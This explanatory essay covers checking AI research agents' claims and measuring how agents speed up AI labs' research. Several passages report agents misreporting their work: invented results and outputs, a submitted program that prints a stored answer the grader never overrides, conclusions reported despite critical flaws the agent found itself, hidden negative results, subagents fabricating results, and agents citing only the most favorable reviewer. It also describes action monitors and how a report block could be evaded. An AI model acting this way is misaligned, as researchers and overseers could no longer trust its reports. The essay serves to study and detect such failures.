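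**Asking for the command and output behind each claim** takes a couple of minutes. For each number, the agent quotes the command that produced it and the exact output. A short script then confirms that both appear in the session's transcript, because an agent that invents a result can also invent the output. For the credential vaults, the agent would have had no command to quote, and for the revenue report, the commands would have shown that nobody had run it. This check doesn't catch a real command that measures the wrong thing.

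She opens the raw data and spends 15 minutes comparing what the model received with the complete documents. She checks the three truncated documents she had withheld from the agent, five others from its list of 31, and ten of the 169 it marked as complete. If the agent was wrong about 10% of the 169, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.9¹⁰). She picks them at random herself because the agent might offer the clearest examples.

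Comparing an agent's report with its own scores is sometimes enough to catch an error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight agents on 100 research tasks and examined the files they left behind. One agent wrote in its log that it had beaten the best published result on five of six problems. Its scores were better on only four of those five, and much worse than the published result on the other.

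A researcher can check an agent's result by rerunning the work from a clean state. She copies the script and the original data to an empty folder and runs the agent's command there. This takes her a few minutes, although the computer may need longer. The rerun fails if the result depends on a leftover file, an edit made by hand or an older version of the code. It doesn't reveal a mistake in the script's logic, which produces the same wrong number every time.

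Rerunning an agent's program can also miss a stored answer. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to search for the setting that best protects a quantum computer from errors. The agent submitted a program that printed a stored answer by default. The program could also perform a real search, but the grader never switched on the option for it, so every rerun would have reproduced the stored answer. The agent disclosed this in a comment at the top of the program, so anyone who read the code would have known.

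**Trying to break the main claim** may take an hour. She cuts ten complete documents at different points, adds ten that she leaves whole, and runs the script on all 20. A script that has stored answers or flags every long document fails this test. She then looks for other explanations of the rise from 2 refusals to 13, such as a change in the harness settings between the two runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 2 questions declined in the first run are among the 13 declined in the second, then 11 questions changed from answered to declined and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000.

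**A second agent can review the work.** Starting the review takes a minute, but sorting real errors from false alarms can easily take longer than the earlier checks.

**Asking a colleague** takes up their time, so it usually comes last, but it is the only check that can recover a fact that isn't in any file. Anthropic reports that the user found four factual errors in the session where Claude wrote a long tutorial about running optimizations on a different chip. A requested triple-check found four more bugs, including a function that Claude had invented. The most basic problem was that the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant, because the production models used something else. Claude had read the source code without checking what was in use. A sentence-by-sentence check could have missed this, but anyone on the production team could have pointed it out. A researcher who already knows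 who has the answer should ask that person first, rather than eventually, as the researcher with the misidentified model did.

If she will only use the number to choose which transcripts to read next, the first two checks are probably enough. If the lab will use it to decide what goes into its next main model, she should do all six.

### When agents do the whole project

A report can pass most of these checks and still reach a bad conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyzes tables receives data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance of computing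 power. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People patched a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

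The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. In the tables project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It then argued that no useful signal exists inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had shown only that those six approaches failed in its tests, which relied mostly on artificial changes to the data.

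Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data didn't support them, and they supplied one script that reproduced every result. A researcher who checked each number could therefore have found all of them correct. She would also have had to ask whether the experiments could answer the question, which requires knowing the subject.

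This result has several limitations. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. The instructions required a paper, so an agent couldn't just report that it had found nothing. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, some faults don't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw similar failures, except that this agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

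The outside partner that found Mythos Preview's conclusions overconfident gave it an unpublished machine learning task whose solution depends on five key insights. Anthropic reports that the model rediscovered four, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. The model missed the fifth and didn't complete the task, partly because it ran short of time and partly because it misjudged the quality of its own ideas.

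The task was well defined and gave clear feedback fairly quickly, which the testers warned may have made it unusually easy to automate. When an agent can measure every idea, a wrong conclusion soon produces a bad score. The two NeurIPS projects had no such measure. That probably explains part of the difference, but Mythos Preview is also a stronger model than Opus 4.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

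METR saw a similar contrast within one model. An early version of Mythos 5 solved several of METR's hardest software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But Anthropic quotes METR as saying that on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

### Finding the flaw and reporting the result anyway

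Fei and colleagues examined many more projects than Kirgis and colleagues, but in less depth. They took 100 tasks from published work in seven scientific fields. Thirty tasks have a score to improve. For the other 70, the agent gets only a description of the state of the field and an unresolved problem. Eight agents each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. They used models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.8 and some much smaller models. Each agent had to plan, search the literature, run experiments, analyze them, write a report and review it.

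Experts read complete runs and listed 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then checked the code, logs and data from all 800 runs for these failures and found 12,712 instances, about 16 per run. Only 7.9% of them were engineering problems. In 77.5% of runs the conclusion didn't follow from the method, and in 72.1% the code didn't do what the report described. The evidence of such mismatches was usually in the agent's own folder.

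In the most common failure, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical flaw during its review and reported the conclusion anyway. One agent tested whether a simple model could forecast the energy needs of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network. It opened its report by stating that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained 7.6% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60% is typical. In its review section, the agent called its main finding "uninterpretable". It did not retrain the network or compare the simple model with a basic forecast, though each would have taken about one line of code.

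The 82.5% figure is uncertain. On 50 runs that experts had also labeled, 85% of the judge's findings were correct, and it found 81% of the failures. If the judge were equally precise for this failure, about 564 of the 660 flagged runs would be right, or 70% of all runs. But Fei and colleagues don't report accuracy for each kind of failure, and they treat the group that includes this one as less reliable because it depends more on interpretation. The experts had also refined the categories on those 50 runs, which probably raised the agreement. A more cautious conclusion is that most runs contained this failure.

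These agents worked without supervision and were not required to act on their own reviews. A researcher who reads the review section before the summary would catch many of these cases, including the forecast. She can also tell the agent to put the most serious known flaw in the same sentence as the main result.

### What a reviewing agent adds

Anthropic found in retrospect that automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This is encouraging, because those bugs had got past any checks in place at the time, but about two-thirds would still have gone through. The figure doesn't measure how many harmless changes the review would also have flagged. It also covers code, where a reviewer can often see the fault by reading, whereas a conclusion can be wrong because of an experiment that nobody ran.

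Adding reviewers helps less if they overlook the same errors. Suppose one reviewing agent misses 40 of 100 errors. A second agent with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would catch 24 of those 40 and leave 16. If it instead misses four-fifths of the errors that the first one missed, 32 remain.

There is some evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses. In Fei and colleagues' study, four kinds of failure, including hiding negative results and using tests that can't fail, were among the ten most common for all eight agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated most of the mistakes Opus 4.8 had made on the tables project. This evidence is indirect because it concerns mistakes agents make in their own work, and a model that makes a mistake might still notice it in someone else's report.

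The AI reviews in the two NeurIPS projects noticed many of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent access to outside AI review tools and a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished paper. Over about 15 rounds, the subagent never accepted a paper. In its final review of the tables paper, it objected that failing with six hand-designed statistics doesn't prove that nothing would work, which was also Nguyen's main criticism. But the reviews were too mild. They mostly recommended a "weak reject" where the experts saw a clear rejection, and they mixed the fatal problems with many minor ones. Since both papers were bad, the experiment also can't show whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

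The agents made poor use of these reviews. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a different approach. An agent that can choose among reviewers may also give the most weight to the most favorable one. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports even though the other reviews were much harsher.

Fei and colleagues suggest that software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim it questioned in its own review. They didn't test this. Such a block would probably have stopped the energy forecast, but an agent could get past it by softening its wording or writing a less critical review. It seems safer for a person to decide which objections the agent must resolve and what would count as resolving them.

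Reviewers also do better with access to the files. When Fei and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the transcript and one chance to answer, it found 64% of the failures that experts had identified, compared with 81% for the judge that could open files and run code. The comparison overstates the benefit of access alone, because that judge also had detailed rules and a program that sent weak analyses back for another try. But reviewers can't see some errors from a report, such as when it describes a method that the code never carries out.

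Telling a main agent to distrust its subagents can also help. Kirgis and colleagues told their main agents to double-check subagents' work. They found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught all five. In Anthropic's cases of the misidentified model and the alert that went off too early, the main agent passed on a subagent's claim without properly checking it. Five cases are too few to be sure that the instruction made the difference, but including it takes almost no effort.

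To check the count of cut documents, the researcher would start the reviewing agent in a new session, preferably with a model from another company. She would give it the question, the files and the report, but not the first agent's reasoning, and ask for the most damaging error it can demonstrate with a command. She can also estimate how many errors it misses by planting some in the report. If she plants five and the reviewer finds three of them plus six real errors, it catches about 60%, so the report probably contained about ten real errors and four remain. Five planted errors give only a rough estimate, and if they are easier to spot than the real ones, more than four remain.

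## What agents do to the speed of research

Running all six checks on one agent's count could take a researcher most of a day, so delegation saves less time than the agent's speed suggests. The saving for a whole lab is harder to work out, because companies cite figures that measure quite different things as evidence of acceleration. The invented case shows how these figures differ.

| Measure | In the invented case |
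|---|---|
| Agent activity | Her agents run for a combined 25 hours in one day |
| Output per researcher | She tests eight training mixtures in a week instead of two |
| Time to a finished result | The lab decides on her change after 6 days instead of 10 |
| Progress of the models | The lab's next model is better, or ready sooner |

A rise in one row doesn't guarantee a rise in the next. If none of the eight mixtures beats the current one, she has produced four times as much without improving the model. She could also triple her output by running three projects side by side, even if each took as long as before.

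### Agent activity

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. With an eight-hour workday, that is 24.8 hours of total agent runtime for every eight hours a person worked, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human labor.

This doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people. An hour that an agent spends on a wrong explanation counts as much as an hour on the right one, and if three subagents read the same transcript, the reading time is counted three times. Runtime can also understate an agent's contribution, because an agent may take ten minutes to write a script that would take a person all afternoon.

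Spending rose even faster. At the start of the year, OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $140,000 over 230 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Because that gap is so wide, a minority of heavy users could account for most of the 3.1 agent-workdays.

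The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that most of the increase came late. On OpenAI's chart, median spending was about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, stayed near that level into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, part of the jump could reflect a higher price per token rather than more work done by the model.

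About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions that Anthropic analyzed that month, or at least 21,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. People can read only a tiny part of what this many agents do.

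### Output per researcher

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with wider use of Codex, but also that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025.

Suppose a researcher ran 10 experiments a month last year and runs 20 now, with twice as many chips. If a shortage of chips limited her last year, she would probably have reached 20 without agents. If she was short of time to set up experiments, the extra chips would have sat idle without agents, so the agents deserve most of the credit. The number of experiments is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much agents helped. Counting experiments also gives a five-minute test on one chip the same weight as a two-day training run, so the total rises when people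 split one large experiment into several small ones.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's main codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two baselines are not equivalent, because output was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The count is also a loose measure of people's work. In May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of merged code. If an engineer merged 1 unit of code a day in 2024 and merges 8 now, Claude wrote at least 6.4 of those 8. That leaves up to 1.6 units that Anthropic doesn't attribute to Claude, which is more than the engineer's entire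 output in 2024. Hardly anyone types more code by hand now than before agents. The extra code probably comes from two sources that Anthropic mentions in a footnote, which are Claude's code that its records miss and code generated by other programs.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, employees said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This included interactive dashboards, documentation and small fixes to badly organized code.

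Because of this new work, planned work grows less than total output. If 27% of the 59% is new, new tasks make up about 16% of everything the employees do. When output rises from 1 to 1.5, about 0.24 of the 1.5 is new, which leaves 1.26 for planned work, a gain of roughly 26% rather than 50%. The new tasks may still be worth doing, and a dashboard that exposes a fault in a training run can save days, but most of them don't make the next model arrive sooner.

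### Time to a finished result

Agents speed up only part of a project. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect on the whole. If agents make a share *p* of the original work *s* times as fast, and checking their work adds a share *c* of the original time, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* + *c*).

Say the researcher's project takes 10 days. She spends 6 of them writing code, building data and reading transcripts, which agents can help with. She spends the other 4 waiting for training runs, getting colleagues to review the code, and deciding what to try. If agents make the first kind of work four times as fast, the 6 days become 1.5 and the project takes 5.5 days, a speedup of 1.8. If checking the agents' work adds one day, the project takes 6.5 days and the speedup is 1.5.

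Faster agents soon stop making much difference:

| Speed of the agents' part | Overall speedup | With a day of extra checking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 40 times | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Instant | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Once the agents are four times as fast, the 4 days of work they don't do make up 73% of the project instead of 40%. Cutting those 4 days to 3 would raise the speedup from 1.8 to 2.2, slightly more than doubling the agents' speed again would. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own work, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort.

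Human review has already become one such limit at Anthropic, as agents pushed more code around the company. A review queue can delay individual results even as output rises. Suppose a team writes 20 code changes a day and its reviewers can read 25. If agents raise the number of changes to 80, the backlog grows by 55 a day. After ten working days, 550 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait 22 working days, or about a month, for review, even though it took less time to write.

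Computing power is another limit. Writing the code faster with an agent doesn't shorten a 17-hour training run, and if every researcher launches more runs, each may wait longer for chips. OpenAI says computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Choosing a direction takes less time, but a poor choice can waste all the work that follows. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and its staff now generate far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

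Published evidence on the time from an idea to a finished result is mostly anecdotal. One Anthropic engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could now take a couple of hours with colleagues in the room. The agent did the typing, and it worked fast enough for colleagues to respond on the spot instead of waiting for a meeting. The example doesn't show how common such projects are.

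### What staff believe and what METR measured

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Limiting the question to those projects excludes much of the new work that inflated the earlier survey's results. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

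The best-known reason for caution is METR's 2025 trial, which covered 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%. If a task would take 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with AI, but the developers' estimate implied 80. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

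Dividing the poll's 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7, but there is no good reason to think the poll's error is the same size as the trial's. The trial used tools from early 2025, which are now old, so its result is weak evidence of how current agents affect speed. The finding about people's judgment is less dated, because it concerns how well they can imagine doing the same task another way. Anthropic also points out that AI did badly in the trial on the kinds of work Anthropic's staff keep for themselves, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large codebase. People who choose well what to delegate may gain more than a trial with assigned tasks would show.

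However, some Anthropic employees in the August 2025 survey reported spending significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some had to clean up Claude's code or work to understand code they had not written. Others were testing more thoroughly or persisting with problems they would once have abandoned, so the extra time isn't always wasted.

METR's later experiment may have understated the benefit of AI, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks out of ten and 60% on the other three, and all ten take equally long without it. The true saving is 25%, but if developers hold back those three, the experiment finds 10%. Developers in such trials can themselves overstate the benefit, so the true saving probably lies somewhere between a trial's estimate and a poll's.

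METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. For example, Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these numbers would fall if it talked the question through with the respondents, because that happened with the previous model.

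### From faster researchers to better models

Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Only acceleration due to AI counts, not acceleration from hiring people or buying chips.

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed technical staff about how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic then estimated the effect on research progress using its best estimate of elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when researchers' output rises by 1%. The elasticity is well below 1 because promising ideas need large tests before a lab can rely on them, and those tests need computing power. Anthropic concluded that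 progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling its speed this way would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Those statements are enough to reconstruct an approximate figure. If the elasticity *e* is constant, a productivity gain of *u* speeds up progress by *u*^*e*. A gain ten times as large as 4 is 40, so

40^*e* = 2, which gives *e* ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

On this reading, researchers who are four times as productive speed up progress by only about 30%. That is a smaller speedup than Amdahl's law gave for the ten-day project, so Anthropic's statement that the multiplier is below 2 looks cautious.

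By August, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa's account of the unredacted risk report. With the same elasticity, a multiplier of 1.9 would require staff to be about 30 times as productive as without AI. An increase from 4 to 30 in four months is hard to believe. More likely, Anthropic changed its method or now includes experiments that agents run largely by themselves. Either way, the result depends heavily on an elasticity that outsiders can't check.

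Labs can also look for acceleration in their models' test scores. Anthropic adapted a public index from Epoch AI that places models and benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to the recent ones up to Mythos Preview. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company placed the break between the two groups.

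Estimates of acceleration depend as much on the choice of index as on the choice of break. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's public index. On Anthropic's version, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while high-level math has more influence on Epoch AI's. Few benchmarks were also hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely on Anthropic's scale.

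Even a real acceleration might not be due to AI. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that the models of the time had not helped them significantly. It calls this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are confidential. The steeper line also reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so it can't show how much that model speeds up work on its successors.

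Anthropic concluded mainly from daily use that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, because the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. METR later objected to a similar argument in the February report, because research could accelerate substantially long before AI can do all of it. Anthropic had already considered this possibility in its April card but called it unlikely by default. In the same card, it said it was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than it had been for any earlier model. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July, and in its September card it judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing research staff.

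### Claims that shrank

Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview in late February 2026. In the first weeks, there were several claims that it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on each and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, an apparent discovery was the model reliably carrying out an approach that a person had specified. In others, Anthropic reconstructed the full timeline and it became unclear who deserved the credit.

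This evidence is useful because Anthropic had direct access to the people and records involved. But the company acknowledges a bias in its method, because it followed up mainly on claims of success. It would have been less likely to find a case where Claude supplied the key idea and a researcher remembered it as her own. Some early claims about human discoveries probably also turn out to be overstated when checked.

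A lab can settle such disputes more easily if each project keeps a dated log of who proposed the question, the method and the decisive test. In the invented case, suppose an agent tells the researcher that fewer unanswerable items would reduce needless refusals. If the agent had read the same idea in notes she wrote two days earlier, it did not discover the idea.

### The share of work that Claude leads

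In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale and draws on Slack messages and other internal records. By August, AI was doing at least large parts of the task under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems help to evaluate work done by AI.

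Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who leads the work, and an agent can lead a task without finishing it any sooner. Amdahl's law shows how wide the range is. Suppose the percentages were shares of working time. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% in the middle category also took half the time, the speedup would be

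1 / (0.10 + 0.64/2) ≈ 2.4.

If Claude led the 26% at a person's pace and the rest took as long as before, there would be no speedup. The rise from under 1% to 26% still matters because it shows how quickly people are handing over control of whole tasks, but it is better evidence that the company has changed how it works than that it has become faster.

### When OpenAI restricted its own agents

OpenAI's security measures in July and August 2026 were an unplanned test of how these figures relate to one another. On July 20, the company shut down the service that runs its training environments. From then until August 6, the chips for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models were busy, but most of their computing power went to runs that tested safety and security improvements.

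The further restriction on August 7 followed early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing power fell 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the loss.

These percentages reveal how large each part was. If Astra-class models had 1 unit of computing power before August 7, they lost 0.592. Other models gained 85% of that, or 0.503. Since this was a 17.2% increase, they must have started with about 2.9 units. Astra-class models thus had roughly a quarter of the total before the restriction and a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%. (The calculation covers the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, and not all of its computing.)

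OpenAI concludes that researchers use chips for other work when new rules block one kind, and that debates about slowing AI development should take this into account. Its researchers gave similar accounts. But similar amounts of computing power don't necessarily produce similar progress. Experiments on a less capable model may be a poor substitute, since methods that work on one model can fail on another, as one agent's method did when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

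The restrictions also show that research activity can increase while work on the best models is held back. Between July and late August, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose roughly fourfold, and experiments per experimenter reached a record. Over the same period, OpenAI paused or restricted training on its most capable models, which neither measure reflected.

### Whether the gains compound

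Anthropic expects the gains to build on each other even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most other progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents are already good at much of this. If setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and agents do the rest, each person can steer far more projects. If people did 5% of the work and the rest were instant, Amdahl's law would allow research to go at most 20 times faster.

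The weak point is the assumption that agents can take over all of the other 95%. In the ten-day project, 40% of the time went to waiting, review and decisions, and faster coding did not shorten any of it. Anthropic accepts that the slowest parts limit the overall pace, and suggests that organizations may get better at finding and fixing them. It also sees early signs that Claude's judgment is improving, though the tests of suggested next steps covered only short moments in a session.

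Even if agents remove every human bottleneck, the gains may fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. In a feedback loop, a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems keep speeding up progress without growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether full automation of research is sufficient for this depends on how strongly each part of the process responds to the others, though some writers assume that it is.

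One way to express that strength is the "returns to R&D", which the forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* defines through a doubling of research effort. If software then becomes 2^*r* times as efficient, the returns are *r*. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and effort doubles once. Software becomes 1.41 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 1.41 times as many AI researchers. Their extra effort improves the software by another factor of 1.19, then 1.09, and so on. The exponents form the series

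*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*), for *r* below 1.

With *r* = 0.5, the sum is 1, so all the rounds together double the software's efficiency. With *r* = 0.8, the sum is 4, so efficiency rises by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If *r* is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink and the total gain has no limit. This simplified calculation ignores the computing power that experiments need. If the number of chips stayed the same, that need would make the gains end sooner.

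Reports from the labs don't yet show which case applies. OpenAI's record number of experiments came while its computing power was growing, so it doesn't show what agents could do without more chips. Gains that compound only for a while can also look the same in their first year as gains that never stop. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance. It finds existing evidence insufficient for forecasting and notes that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

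*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would help measure automation, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. If agents are replacing people's work, more of a lab's budget should go to chips and less to salaries. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Anthropic has published a first figure on this. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and about 12% of the portion used by AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips (Raj, *AI is now building AI*).
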